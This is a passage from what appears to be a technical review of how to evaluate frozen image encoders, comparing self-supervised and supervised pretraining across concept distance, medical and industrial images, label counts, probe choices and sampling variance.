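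That test changed the categories but still used ordinary photographs from one collection. Tests on skin lesions and X-rays change the kind of image as well. Some of their results favor self-supervised pretraining and others favor supervised pretraining, and most of these studies are not few-shot tests.

### Ranking categories by distance

*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) introduces the benchmark ImageNet-CoG. Its known categories are the usual 1,000 from ImageNet. Its novel categories come from the full ImageNet collection, whose categories belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which "tiger cat", for example, lies below "cat".

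The researchers removed the known categories and everything above them in the hierarchy, because a network trained on tiger cats has already been trained on cats. They also removed people, 70 offensive or ambiguous categories, any category with fewer than 782 images, and any category that contained another candidate. This left 5,146 categories.

To measure how close two categories are, they used Lin similarity:

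$$\mathrm{sim}(c_1,c_2) = \frac{2\,I(c_{12})}{I(c_1)+I(c_2)}, \qquad I(c) = -\log p(c)$$

Here $c_{12}$ is the most specific concept that includes both categories, and $p(c)$ is the share of all concepts that fall under $c$. Two categories are similar if a narrow concept covers them both. Suppose a hierarchy has 20,000 concepts and each category counts as one. If the narrowest concept covering both categories contains 100 others, their similarity is 0.53. If it contains 4,000, their similarity is 0.16, and if it is the top of the hierarchy, their similarity is zero.

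A novel category's similarity to ImageNet is its highest similarity to any of the 1,000 known categories. The researchers ranked the candidates by this similarity and divided them into five levels of 1,000 categories each, from L1 (the closest) to L5 (the most distant). Each level has about 1.1 million training images, almost as many as ImageNet itself, and 50 test images per category.

They then tested 31 pretrained networks. They froze each one, scaled its feature vectors to length 1, and fitted logistic regression using 1 to 128 labelled images per category, or all the labelled images. Each test covered all 1,000 categories in a level at once.

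### How the ranking changes with distance

The clearest comparison is between two ResNet-50s trained on the same ImageNet photographs, one with labels and the other with DINO. The table gives DINO's accuracy minus the supervised network's, in percentage points:

| Test categories | 1 image | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | −21.4 | −22.6 | −14.8 | −1.0 |
| L1 (closest) | −6.1 | −5.7 | −1.9 | +3.2 |
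| L2 | −3.1 | −3.2 | −0.3 | +4.1 |
| L3 | −2.0 | −1.3 | +0.9 | +4.2 |
| L4 | −1.5 | −1.1 | +1.3 | +4.5 |
| L5 (most distant) | +0.4 | +1.9 | +4.4 | +5.6 |

DINO does better relative to the supervised network as the categories become more distant. It needs 64 labelled images per category to overtake the supervised network on L1, 32 on L2, 16 on L3 and only one on L5. With all the labels, DINO leads on every novel level.

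The other nine self-supervised networks follow the same trend less strongly than DINO, which is the best of the ten for distant categories. All ten are ResNet-50s. With all the labels, none of them beat the supervised network on the known categories, but six did on L1 and eight did on L5. With 16 images per category, only four beat it on L5, and with one image per category only DINO did, by 12.6% to 12.2%.

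The choice of supervised network matters just as much. The ordinary ResNet-50 is a fairly weak representative, as a comparison on L5 shows:

| Network | Pretraining | 1 image | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12.2% | 33.8% | 52.0% |
| ResNet-50 | DINO, no labels | 12.6% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| DeiT-S, distilled | ImageNet labels | 15.0% | 37.6% | 52.8% |
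| NAT-M4 | ImageNet labels | 15.3% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP, captions | 15.9% | 41.5% | 56.7% |

DeiT-S is a vision transformer about the size of a ResNet-50. NAT-M4 has only 7.6 million parameters and was designed by an automated search. Both are supervised, and both beat DINO with one image per category, even on the categories least like those in their training labels. Sariyildiz and colleagues conclude that self-supervised features generalise better than those of any supervised network of the same size. Their results support this when all the labels are available, but not in the few-shot tests.

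These comparisons also mix the effect of labels with that of architecture, and the study included no version of DeiT-S or NAT-M4 trained without labels. Adding a projection head to the supervised ResNet-50 might also have reduced DINO's lead on L5, since adding one eliminated BYOL's lead in tests by Wang and colleagues.

To check whether the distant levels were simply harder regardless of what a network had learned before, the researchers also fine-tuned the supervised ResNet-50 on each level separately. The frozen features fell further behind the fine-tuned network as distance grew, so the features themselves were becoming less suitable. The researchers also ranked the same 5,000 categories by the similarity of their written descriptions, using word vectors learned from Wikipedia. Accuracy fell less across this ranking than across the WordNet ranking.

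### When is a category really novel?

A test category can appear in the pretraining images without being one of the labels, which favours the self-supervised network. It can also be an ImageNet category under another name, which favours the network trained on ImageNet's labels.

**Overlap with the pretraining labels favours supervised networks.** In the first two rows of the DINO table, with one labelled image per category, the supervised ResNet-50 leads by 21 points on known categories and by 6 on the closest novel ones. Training on the labels therefore adds roughly 15 points to its lead in this test, but only about 4 when all the labels are used. This makes label overlap especially misleading in few-shot tests, such as those on pet breeds that ImageNet's labels already distinguish.

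Removing exact matches between category names is not enough to prevent overlap between pretraining and test categories. Sariyildiz and colleagues had to exclude "cat" because "tiger cat" was already a pretraining category, and a test collection that labels its images "cat" would raise the same problem.

**Self-supervised networks probably have an advantage when the unfamiliar categories appear unlabelled in the pretraining images.** Suppose that a pretraining photograph labelled "desk" also shows a vase. Cross-entropy trains the supervised network only to recognise the desk. A self-supervised loss does not use the label, so the network may learn something useful about vases as well.

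Sariyildiz and colleagues looked for supposedly novel categories that had appeared in pretraining without their labels. They applied classifiers trained on novel categories to ImageNet's own images, and the reverse. About 2.7% of the images received a prediction with more than 99% confidence, and the researchers found several arguable cases among them. They think such cases are too rare to affect their conclusions. This seems reasonable for ImageNet, although a search that relies on very confident predictions will miss small or partly hidden objects.

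The problem is much greater for models trained on images from the web. DINOv3's training images probably include examples of nearly every category in the standard tests. This gives it an advantage over a supervised network trained only on ImageNet, which may not contain any pictures of a given test category. A model trained on captioned images likely has an advantage over DINOv3, because its training data may include both the pictures and the category names.

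On ImageNet-CoG with one image per category, CLIP scores 3 points below the supervised ResNet-50 on L1 and almost 4 points above it on L5. CLIP's lead on L5 does not show that captions help a network generalise to distant categories, because the levels measure distance from ImageNet's labels, which CLIP did not train on. A category on L5 may be as familiar to CLIP as one on L1. For this reason, Sariyildiz and colleagues say that their networks trained on web data are not directly comparable with the others.

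The surest way to make the test categories unfamiliar to both networks is to exclude their images from pretraining, as Kataoka and colleagues did with CIFAR-100. That requires training both networks from scratch, which is hardly practical with billions of images.

### Unfamiliar images can also be hard images

ImageNet-CoG cannot show what happens when the images themselves look different. A low score on such images can have two causes, which *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (2022) measures separately. Domain similarity is how closely the test collection resembles the pretraining images. Few-shot difficulty is how hard the test collection's categories are to learn from a few examples, and it depends only on that collection.

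The paper ranks eight collections on both measures and uses true few-shot tests, with five categories and 600 rounds:

| Collection | Similarity to ImageNet (1 = most similar) | Few-shot difficulty (1 = hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 1 | 6 |
| CUB (bird species) | 2 | 3 |
| Cars | 3 | 4 |
| Plantae (plant species) | 4 | 5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 5 | 7 |
| CropDisease (diseased leaves) | 6 | 8 |
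| ISIC (skin lesions) | 7 | 2 |
| ChestX (chest X-rays) | 8 | 1 |

Similarity to ImageNet and difficulty are only loosely related, with a rank correlation of about −0.3. Diseased leaves look less like ImageNet's photographs than birds do, yet they are the easiest of the eight to learn. Skin lesions and chest X-rays are both unfamiliar and hard. An encoder that does badly on them may have unsuitable features, or the categories may differ so subtly that any encoder would do badly with five examples.

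A fair comparison therefore tests both encoders on the same collection. Ericsson and colleagues did this on four collections of unfamiliar images, and several self-supervised networks beat the supervised one. The more recent studies below also compare encoders on the same images, but with many more labels.

### Skin lesions

Haggerty and Chandra (2024), in *Self-supervised learning for skin cancer diagnosis with limited training data*, compared two ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, one with labels and one with Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins is a non-contrastive method that makes each output number agree between two views of an image while keeping different output numbers uncorrelated.

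The researchers froze both encoders and trained linear probes to distinguish eight types of lesion. The self-supervised features gave 66.3% accuracy and the supervised ones 59.3%. These are averages over 35 runs with different starting probe weights, and the standard deviations were about one point or less, so random variation in fitting the probe does not explain the gap.

This is a small-data test rather than a few-shot one. The probes were trained on 2,554 images, with 55 to 500 per lesion type, whereas most few-shot tests use at most 16 labelled examples per category.

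The accuracies also need careful interpretation because ordinary moles make up 55% of the 19,423 test images, so a classifier that called everything a mole would score 55%. Moles were only a fifth of the probes' training images, so the probes did not have this bias built in. But the seven-point gap still depends heavily on how well each probe recognised moles, and it is a poor measure of performance on the rarer lesions, some of which are cancerous. An accuracy averaged equally over the eight types would be more informative.

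### Industrial inspection

In factory inspection, Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, found no such advantage for self-supervised features. They compared two versions of ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network. One trained on ImageNet's labels, and the other learned to imitate a large DINOv3 network. With the encoders frozen, the results were:

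| Task | Labelled training images | DINOv3 | ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining defects in steel | 5,332 | 62.40 | 62.04 |
| Outlining defects in rubber rings | 158 | 72.32 | 73.25 |
| Outlining aircraft in aerial images | 4,474 | 70.36 | 72.89 |
| Locating defects in X-rays of metal castings | 706 | 7.88 | 21.32 |

The first two rows report mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The last two report average precision, which is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. All scores are out of 100, but scores for different tasks are not comparable.

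The steel scores differ by only 0.36, and each comes from a single training run, so another random seed could easily reverse their order. The supervised features are slightly better on the next two tasks and far better on the X-rays.

None of these tests are few-shot, though the rubber-ring test comes close to a small-data one. They also don't use linear probes. The researchers trained a large network on top of each frozen encoder to locate or outline the objects. This network can combine features nonlinearly, so it can score well even if the features are not linearly separable.

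Gharbage and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 did badly on the castings because X-rays differ so much from photographs on the web. That can only be part of the explanation, since ImageNet also consists of ordinary photographs. For the aerial images, they mention the possibility that something was lost when a convolutional network was trained to imitate a vision transformer, and this could apply to the X-rays too. Testing a self-supervised ConvNeXt trained directly on images would help to distinguish between these explanations.

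### Chest radiographs

A much larger study, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that DINOv3 does not have a general problem with X-rays. It used 816,183 chest radiographs from seven collections, six of adults and one of children, and started from networks pretrained with DINOv2, DINOv3 or ImageNet labels.

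The score is the AUROC, the probability that a network rates a random image with a condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 50%. With a ConvNeXt-B network and 512 by 512 pixel images, DINOv3 beat ImageNet pretraining on all six adult collections, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. On the children's radiographs, DINOv3 scored 73.6% and ImageNet pretraining scored 74.0%, which is not a significant difference.

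The advantage also held when the researchers trained on radiographs from one institution and tested on two collections from elsewhere. The network scored 78.3% and 80.7% with DINOv3, compared with 77.0% and 79.8% with ImageNet pretraining.

DINOv3's advantage over ImageNet pretraining depended on reliable labels. In an experiment with a vision transformer, DINOv3 scored 90.3% and ImageNet pretraining 86.4% when the labels were clean. When the researchers corrupted 40% of the training labels, DINOv3 fell to 77.9% and ImageNet pretraining to 80.7%.

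The training sets ranged from 7,728 to 153,255 radiographs, so this was not a few-shot or small-data test. The researchers fine-tuned the whole network in these comparisons. They also tested the largest DINOv3 network with frozen weights, but not a frozen supervised one, so the study does not show which features would work better in a few-shot probe.

The study and the one on castings differ in the amount of training data, the task (naming a condition rather than locating a defect) and the size of the network. Any of these differences might explain why DINOv3 has an advantage on one set of X-rays but not the other.

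### Does training on labels discard useful detail?

A common explanation for the good results of self-supervised features, suggested by Islam and colleagues, is that supervised training erases detail its own categories do not require. For example, the shade at the edge of a mole does not help distinguish dogs from cars, so training on ImageNet's labels does little to preserve it. Haggerty and Chandra give a similar explanation for their skin-lesion results.

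The results on ImageNet-CoG fit this explanation in two ways. The supervised ResNet-50 falls further behind DINO as the categories become more distant, as we would expect if it had kept mainly the information needed to predict its training labels. Some techniques that improve accuracy on the known categories also lower it on the distant ones. CutMix, for example, pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. It raised the supervised ResNet-50's accuracy on known categories from 75.8% to 78.3%, but lowered it on L5 from 52.0% to 45.8%. The related techniques MixUp and ReLabel had similar effects.

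A better fit to the known categories does not always lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. MEAL-v2, a ResNet-50 trained by distillation, gained four points on the known categories, reaching 80.1%, and lost nothing on L5, where it scored 52.2%. The harm from CutMix may come specifically from mixing labels.

Lost detail also accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy with distance. With all the labels, the supervised ResNet-50 scores 15.9 points lower on L5 than on L1. DINO, which had no labels to specialise in during pretraining, drops 13.5 points. Most of the drop must have causes that affect both networks, such as pretraining images that show few objects like those in L5.

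The casting X-ray results count more directly against the explanation. Locating small defects requires fine detail, yet the frozen supervised features scored almost three times as high as DINOv3's. They should not have scored higher if supervised training had discarded that detail, unless the imitation training had removed even more of it from the DINOv3 network.

A further experiment by Haggerty and Chandra helps show where in the network the loss might occur. They retrained only the last three layers of the supervised encoder with Barlow Twins, using the same 2,554 skin images without their labels. The linear probe's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.6%. The same retraining raised the self-supervised encoder's accuracy from 66.3% to 69.4%, so the gap shrank from seven points to less than two.

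The retrained layers could only use what the earlier, unchanged layers passed to them. Most of the information that the supervised features seemed to lack must therefore have still been present near the end of the network. Some of the improvement comes simply from training on skin images, since the self-supervised encoder improved too, but the supervised encoder gained more than twice as much.

Wang and colleagues' results with projection heads also suggest this. Sariyildiz and colleagues took the supervised features from the layer just before the classifier, where any such loss should be greatest. Probing an earlier layer of the same ResNet-50 on L5 would show how much of DINO's lead comes from the choice of layer.

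## Do the number of examples and the choice of probe change the ranking?

The ranking of the same frozen encoders can reverse when the probe is trained on three labelled images per category rather than a thousand. The choice of probe can change a score by more than 20 percentage points, but it changes the ranking less often than the number of examples does, provided that every encoder gets the same probe.

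In the tests by Ericsson and colleagues, the aircraft ranking reversed between 20 images per category and all the labels, but the classifier and the number of categories also changed. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) removed most of these differences in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* by testing 169 pretrained encoders on ImageNet with a single procedure.

### Four sources of error

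Dubois and colleagues split a linear probe's error into four parts:

- The approximation error is what remains even if the encoder and probe are trained together on unlimited labelled data. It comes from the limits of the architecture.
- The usability error is the further error from using self-supervised features, when the probe has unlimited labels. It is large if no flat boundary separates the categories well.
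- The probe generalization error comes from fitting the probe to a limited number of labelled images.
- The encoder generalization error comes from pretraining the encoder on a limited number of images.

Measuring these directly would require unlimited data and several new encoders. Dubois and colleagues instead approximate them with four error rates, three of which use the same self-supervised encoder:

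| Error rate | Encoder | Images used to fit the probe | Images used to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | Supervised, same architecture | ImageNet training set | The same images |
| $R_2$ | Self-supervised | ImageNet training set | The same images |
| $R_3$ | Self-supervised | Training set without 50,000 images | Those 50,000 images |
| $R_4$ | Self-supervised | ImageNet training set | ImageNet test set |

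The approximation error is $R_1$, the usability error is $R_2 - R_1$, the probe generalization error is $R_3 - R_2$, and the encoder generalization error is $R_4 - R_3$. They add up to $R_4$, the ordinary full-label error. The third row isolates the probe's generalization error because the encoder was pretrained on the 50,000 images, but the probe was not trained on them.

Reducing usability error often increases probe generalization error. If an encoder gives every image the same features, its usability error is very high, but the probe does equally badly on training images and new ones. A probe can label the training set perfectly if the encoder gives each training image its own coordinate, but it will fail on new images.

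For the best encoders of each year, usability was the largest source of error until about 2019. Probe generalization has been the largest since then, which makes the number of labels more important.

### Why the winner can change

The clearest reversal is between a very wide ResNet-50 trained with SwAV and a large vision transformer trained with MSN. The table shows their errors in percentage points:

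| | SwAV | MSN |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Usability | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Probe generalization | 19.9 | 12.6 |
| Encoder generalization | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Total error, all labels | 23.8 | 25.7 |
| Total error, three images per category | 63.1 | 37.3 |

SwAV is two points ahead with all the labels but 26 points behind with three images per category. Most of its error comes from the probe, and this part of the error grows when labels are scarce.

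A small made-up example shows how two such curves cross. Suppose the error with $m$ labelled images per category is

$$E(m) = a + b\left(\frac{1280}{m}\right)^{0.15}$$

where $a$ is the part that more labels cannot remove and $b$ is the rest of the error at 1,280 images per category, roughly the size of the full ImageNet training set. Encoder A has $a = 4$ and $b = 20$, and encoder B has $a = 14$ and $b = 12$.

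| Images per category (illustration) | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 41.6% |
| 20 | 41.3% | 36.4% |
| 160 | 31.3% | 30.4% |
| 1,280 | 24.0% | 26.0% |

The curves cross where $(1280/m)^{0.15} = (14-4)/(20-12) = 1.25$, at about 290 images per category. An evaluator would choose B with fewer images than that and A with more. The second term behaves like the terms in the directional CDNV bound that shrink as $m$ grows.

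The formula simplifies one that Dubois and colleagues fitted to their results, and the exponent of 0.15 comes from that fit. Their version calculates $a$ and $b$ from the four errors and assigns about half of the usability error to each. It accounted for 94% of the variation in held-out scores, but it can be far off for a particular pair of models. With three images per category, it predicts errors of about 53% for SwAV and 48% for MSN. This order is correct, but the real gap is more than four times as large.

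The formula also fails to predict some reversals. DINO and MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo, both have ResNet-50 encoders pretrained on ImageNet. DINO has the higher accuracy with all the labels (74.2% to 73.7%), but the lower accuracy with three images per category (35.9% to 40.4%). DINO's usability and probe generalization errors are both slightly lower than MoCo-v3's, so the formula wrongly predicts that DINO would also be more accurate with three images per category.

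The number of labels can also change the ranking of language-supervised and self-supervised encoders. With all of ImageNet's labels, a large CLIP transformer beats a large MSN transformer by 85.0% to 79.9%. With 1% of the labels, about 13 images per category, CLIP and MSN are almost level at 75.2% and 74.9%. With three images per category, MSN leads by 69.8% to 62.9%. Neither probe uses category names. MSN had an advantage because it was pretrained on ImageNet's own images, whereas CLIP learned from captioned images on the web.

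These experiments do not show where the curves cross for novel categories, because the method for estimating the four errors works only if the encoder was pretrained on the probe's training images.

### Can we tell when more labels will stop helping?

If more labels no longer improve either of two encoders, their order is settled. Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, proposes a way to detect this point from the labelled images already collected. It uses the effective rank, a relative of the participation ratio:

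$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of within-category variance along axis $i$. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of about 2.4, compared with a participation ratio of 2. Gupta divides the effective rank, estimated from $m$ images per category, by $m$. A high value suggests that new images are still adding directions of variation rather than mostly repeating old ones.

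Gupta tested this index on 49 tasks with CLIP features, DINOv2 features or compressed pixel values. Across 492 comparisons, the index had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the gain in accuracy from doubling the number of labelled images. Much of this correlation arises because both the index and the gain fall as $m$ grows, and it drops to 0.32 after controlling for $m$.

The proposed rule is to stop collecting labels when the index falls below 0.02. That happened in only nine comparisons, all two-category tasks on pixel values, where doubling the labels added 0.19 percentage points on average. The index never fell that low for CLIP or DINOv2, which were tested with at most 256 images per category. At an effective rank of 50, the index would need 2,500 images per category to reach 0.02. For modern encoders, the index is therefore at most a rough sign of diminishing returns.

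The index also depends on how the features are scaled, so Gupta is wrong to argue that no invertible linear transformation can change it. If two features have equal variance, the effective rank is 2. Multiplying one of them by 10 lowers it to about 1.06, even though a linear probe can still draw the same flat boundaries. Comparing the index between two encoders is therefore risky, and Gupta did not test whether the index predicts where their accuracy curves cross.

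### A 20-point difference between readouts

*Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Bär, Houlsby and colleagues, 2024) compared two readouts, a linear probe and a trained head, on the same frozen vision transformers. These encoders produce separate features for 196 patches of an image, and a pooling layer combines them into one list. The linear probe uses the pooling layer from pretraining, while the trained head learns a new pooling layer and the final classifier from the few labelled images.

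To help the head learn from so few images, the researchers randomly altered the stored features, trying 18 methods borrowed from image processing. Rotating or shifting the grid of patch features lowered accuracy, but a version of brightness adjustment worked well. This version rescales each feature to lie between 0 and 1 within an image, adds a random amount that is the same for every patch, and reverses the scaling.

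The table shows accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories for three of their encoders. JFT-3B is a private Google collection of nearly 3 billion labelled images, and ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet collection.

| Encoder and pretraining data | Readout | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ImageNet-21k | Linear probe | 52.2% | 72.9% | 76.0% | 77.9% |
| Base, ImageNet-21k | Trained head | 30.6% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
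| Large, ImageNet-21k | Linear probe | 54.7% | 77.1% | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| Large, ImageNet-21k | Trained head | 39.3% | 78.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Base, JFT-3B | Linear probe | 59.6% | 74.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| Base, JFT-3B | Trained head | 52.5% | 75.1% | 77.6% | 79.5% |

With one image per category, the trained head is up to 21.6 points behind the linear probe. The altered features barely help, adding 0.1 points in the worst case. One image per category is probably too few for the head to learn which patches matter, whereas the original pooling layer learned this from millions of labelled images. With five or more images per category, the head matches or beats the probe for these encoders.

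Bär and colleagues tested six encoders, three sizes for each of two pretraining collections, and found the same ranking with either readout at every number of images. The ranking does change with the number of images, as the base JFT-3B encoder beats the large ImageNet-21k one with one image per category but loses to it with five.

Giving different encoders different readouts can produce a misleading ranking. With one image, the base JFT-3B encoder is almost five points ahead of the large ImageNet-21k encoder if both use a linear probe, but it appears to be two points behind if only the JFT-3B encoder gets the trained head.

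The six encoders all learned from category labels, and they differ widely in accuracy. Encoders with more similar accuracy can switch ranks when the readout changes. In the four-loss experiment by Luthra, Mishra and Galanti, cross-entropy beat supervised contrastive learning by 0.4 points on miniImageNet with the centroid rule but lost by 2 points with a linear probe.

Which readout is better also depends on the images. On seven other datasets, with one image per category, the large JFT-3B encoder averaged 55.4% accuracy with the trained head and 49.1% with the linear probe. The difference was greatest on photographs of house numbers, where the trained head reached 50.3% and the linear probe 21.5% with 25 images per category. The patch features evidently contained information about the digits that the original pooling layer did not pass on in a usable form.

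### Layers, heads and penalties

Several less visible choices also change the score, and some matter much more with few labels than with many:

| Choice | Encoder | Effect with few labels | Effect with more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using 384 features instead of 1,536 | Small transformer trained with MUGS | +8.3 points (3 images) | −0.3 (all labels) |
| Taking features after the final projection instead of before it | OpenCLIP | +1.8 (3 images) | −0.1 (all labels) |
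| Including a projection head in pretraining | SimCLR ResNet-50 | +3.4 (5 images) | +14.5 (all labels) |
| Penalising large weights in the trained head | Large JFT-3B transformer | +4.1 (1 image) | 0.0 (25 images) |

The first three rows come from Dubois and colleagues and the last from Bär and colleagues.

**Layer and number of features.** Researchers often join the features of several transformer layers to give a linear probe more features. MUGS, a self-supervised method, gains 0.3 points from this with all the labels but loses 8.3 with three images per category, because the probe can overfit the additional features. This does not contradict Sorscher and colleagues' finding that high dimension helps, because their dimension is not the number of features and the centroid rule has no weights to overfit.

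The same network can score differently in two evaluations if they use different features. When Dubois and colleagues re-tested MUGS, one of its scores with 1% of the labels differed from the published value by four points. They suspect they used a different layer, since the MUGS paper does not specify one. Across their re-tests, more than ten full-label scores differed from published values by over three points. Some of these differences probably arose because they fitted their probes without distorting the images.

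Keeping the projection head usually lowers a self-supervised encoder's probe accuracy. In the original SimCLR experiments, the features before the head scored more than ten points higher than its output in a test that used all the labels. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, is different because its last layer is a linear projection that maps images into the same space as captions. Keeping that layer reduces 1,280 features to 1,024 and helps slightly when labels are scarce.

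Scaling feature vectors to length 1 can change a probe's accuracy, as it did in tests by Tian and colleagues. An evaluator who scales the features of only one encoder could therefore make two equally good encoders score slightly differently.

**The weight penalty.** With a very strong penalty in logistic regression, every predicted probability is close to $1/N$, and the best weights for category $k$ are approximately

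$$w_k \approx \frac{m}{2\lambda}\left(c_k - \bar c\right)$$

where $c_k$ is the category's centroid and $\bar c$ is the average of all the centroids. The boundary between two categories then has the same direction as in the centroid rule. As the penalty approaches zero, the boundary instead approaches the one with the widest margin. With few images in a high-dimensional space these two boundaries are almost the same, so the penalty should matter less there than it does with more images. The trained head in the table is a different case, because it also has a pooling layer to learn.

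Choosing the penalty fairly is difficult. Bär and colleagues chose their settings using 12,811 labelled validation images, although their one-shot training set had only 1,000. Someone with only one labelled image per category could not do this. Holding out part of the training set doesn't work either, because a category whose only image is held out has none left to learn from.

One can choose the probe's regularization penalty by leaving out each image in turn and testing the probe on it. With five images in each of five categories, this gives only 25 predictions, so a single mistake changes the estimated accuracy by four points. It is safer to choose one penalty on unrelated categories and use it for every encoder and every test.

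### How many draws does a one-point difference need?

Even with identical settings, two evaluators will draw different support images. Suppose that accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across five-way rounds. If the scores of two encoders have a correlation of $\rho$ across rounds, the variance of their difference is

$$s^2 = 10^2 + 10^2 - 2\rho \cdot 10^2 = 200(1-\rho)$$

Testing the encoders on separate rounds makes $\rho$ zero, so $s^2 = 200$. Testing them on the same rounds with the correlation of 0.675 that Lafargue and colleagues found in one comparison gives $s^2 = 65$. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends $1.96\,s/\sqrt{T}$ to either side, so narrowing it to one point requires

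$$T = 1.96^2\,s^2$$

rounds. This is not quite enough for a reliable test. If the true difference is exactly one point, the measured difference will be below one point about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. To detect the difference 80% of the time, we have to replace 1.96 with $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$.

| | Interval of ±1 point | 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference |
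|---|---|---|
| Separate rounds | 768 rounds | About 1,570 rounds |
| Same rounds for both encoders | 250 rounds | About 510 rounds |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples these numbers. Using more test images per round helps only a little, because most of the variation comes from the choice of categories and support images. At 80% accuracy, 75 test images contribute a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/75}$, or 4.6 points. Removing this entirely would reduce the total standard deviation from 10 points to 8.9.

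Tests on all 1,000 ImageNet categories need fewer draws, since each draw's result is an average over all of them. Bär and colleagues used five draws for their main results. With five draws, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval rises from 1.96 to 2.78, so a measured difference of one point between two encoders is significant only if that difference has a standard deviation below about 0.8 points across draws.

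All these calculations assume that each round uses new images, which small collections such as DTD cannot supply for hundreds of rounds.

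## What does the score leave out?

A low few-shot score can mean that the features lack the information needed to separate the categories, or that they contain it in a form a linear classifier cannot use. The second is often the case after masked prediction. For example, a linear classifier on a frozen MAE network gets 73.5% on ImageNet, but retraining just the network's last block raises this to 81.0%.

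A high score does not show whether the features encode the position, depth or number of objects, or whether the classifier recognised a heron by its shape or by the water behind it.

### Information that a linear rule cannot use

Suppose an encoder produces two features, each either 0 or 1. Images with features (0,0) or (1,1) belong to category A, and those with (0,1) or (1,0) belong to category B. All four combinations are equally common. This arrangement is called XOR, or "exclusive or", because an image belongs to B when exactly one of its features is 1. The two features together determine the category.

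No linear rule can separate these categories. To put B above a threshold $\beta$ and A below it, the weights would have to satisfy $w_1 > \beta$, $w_2 > \beta$, $0 < \beta$ and $w_1 + w_2 < \beta$. The first three conditions make $w_1 + w_2$ larger than $\beta$, which contradicts the fourth. The best line gets three of the four combinations right. The nearest-centroid rule performs at chance, because both categories have their centroid at (0.5, 0.5).

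Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a third feature allows a linear probe to make no errors, because the sum $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ is 0 throughout A and 1 throughout B. The third feature contains no new information, since it can be calculated from the first two.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that captures this difference:

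$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of allowed classifiers. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy they can reach without the features $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest they can reach with them. In the XOR example, the features provide one bit of usable information if any classifier is allowed, but zero bits if only logistic regression is. Adding the product of the features as another feature raises the usable information for logistic regression to one bit.

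In ordinary information theory, processing data can never add information about the answer. But processing can increase usable information, as in Xu and colleagues' example of decrypting a message. By this standard, a good encoder makes the information in the pixels easier to use.

If the encoder instead produced only $x_1$, its output would lack the information needed to predict the label, and no classifier could do better than 50%. The centroid rule scores 50% in both cases, so we cannot tell from its score which problem an encoder has.

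### Why MAE does badly with linear probes

He and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with MAE and then used ImageNet's labels to train different amounts of the network:

| Part trained with labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 73.5% |
| Classifier and half of the last block | 79.1% |
| Classifier and the whole last block | 81.0% |
| Whole network | 84.9% |
| Whole network, starting from random weights | 82.5% |

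The second row is the best evidence that the pretrained encoder already held the information, because almost the whole encoder stays frozen and the retrained half-block works much like a small nonlinear classifier. The fourth row is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning the whole network can extract new information from the pixels. With over a million labels, even a network that starts from random weights reaches 82.5%, so MAE pretraining accounts for only 2.4 points of the fine-tuned score.

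MoCo v3, a contrastive method, scored higher than MAE with a linear probe on the same architecture. MAE scored higher when He and colleagues retrained one or more blocks, and it led by 2.6 points when they retrained four.

This is partly because MAE's last layers specialise in reconstructing pixels. A deeper decoder can handle some of the reconstruction instead. Increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but barely changed the fine-tuned score.

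Another reason is that MAE spreads information across patches, and its loss never trains a single summary of the image. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) tests an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch before applying a linear classifier. The encoder stays frozen. These are ImageNet scores for four base-sized transformers pretrained on ImageNet without labels:

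| Pretraining | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| SimMIM (also masked prediction) | 15.1% | 51.5% | 65.1% | 83.8% |
| DINO | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| iBOT | 77.0% | 78.7% | 79.2% | 84.0% |

The four networks score within about one point of each other after fine-tuning, but their linear-probe scores span 27 points. The attentive probe closes half of the gap between MAE's linear-probe and fine-tuning scores.

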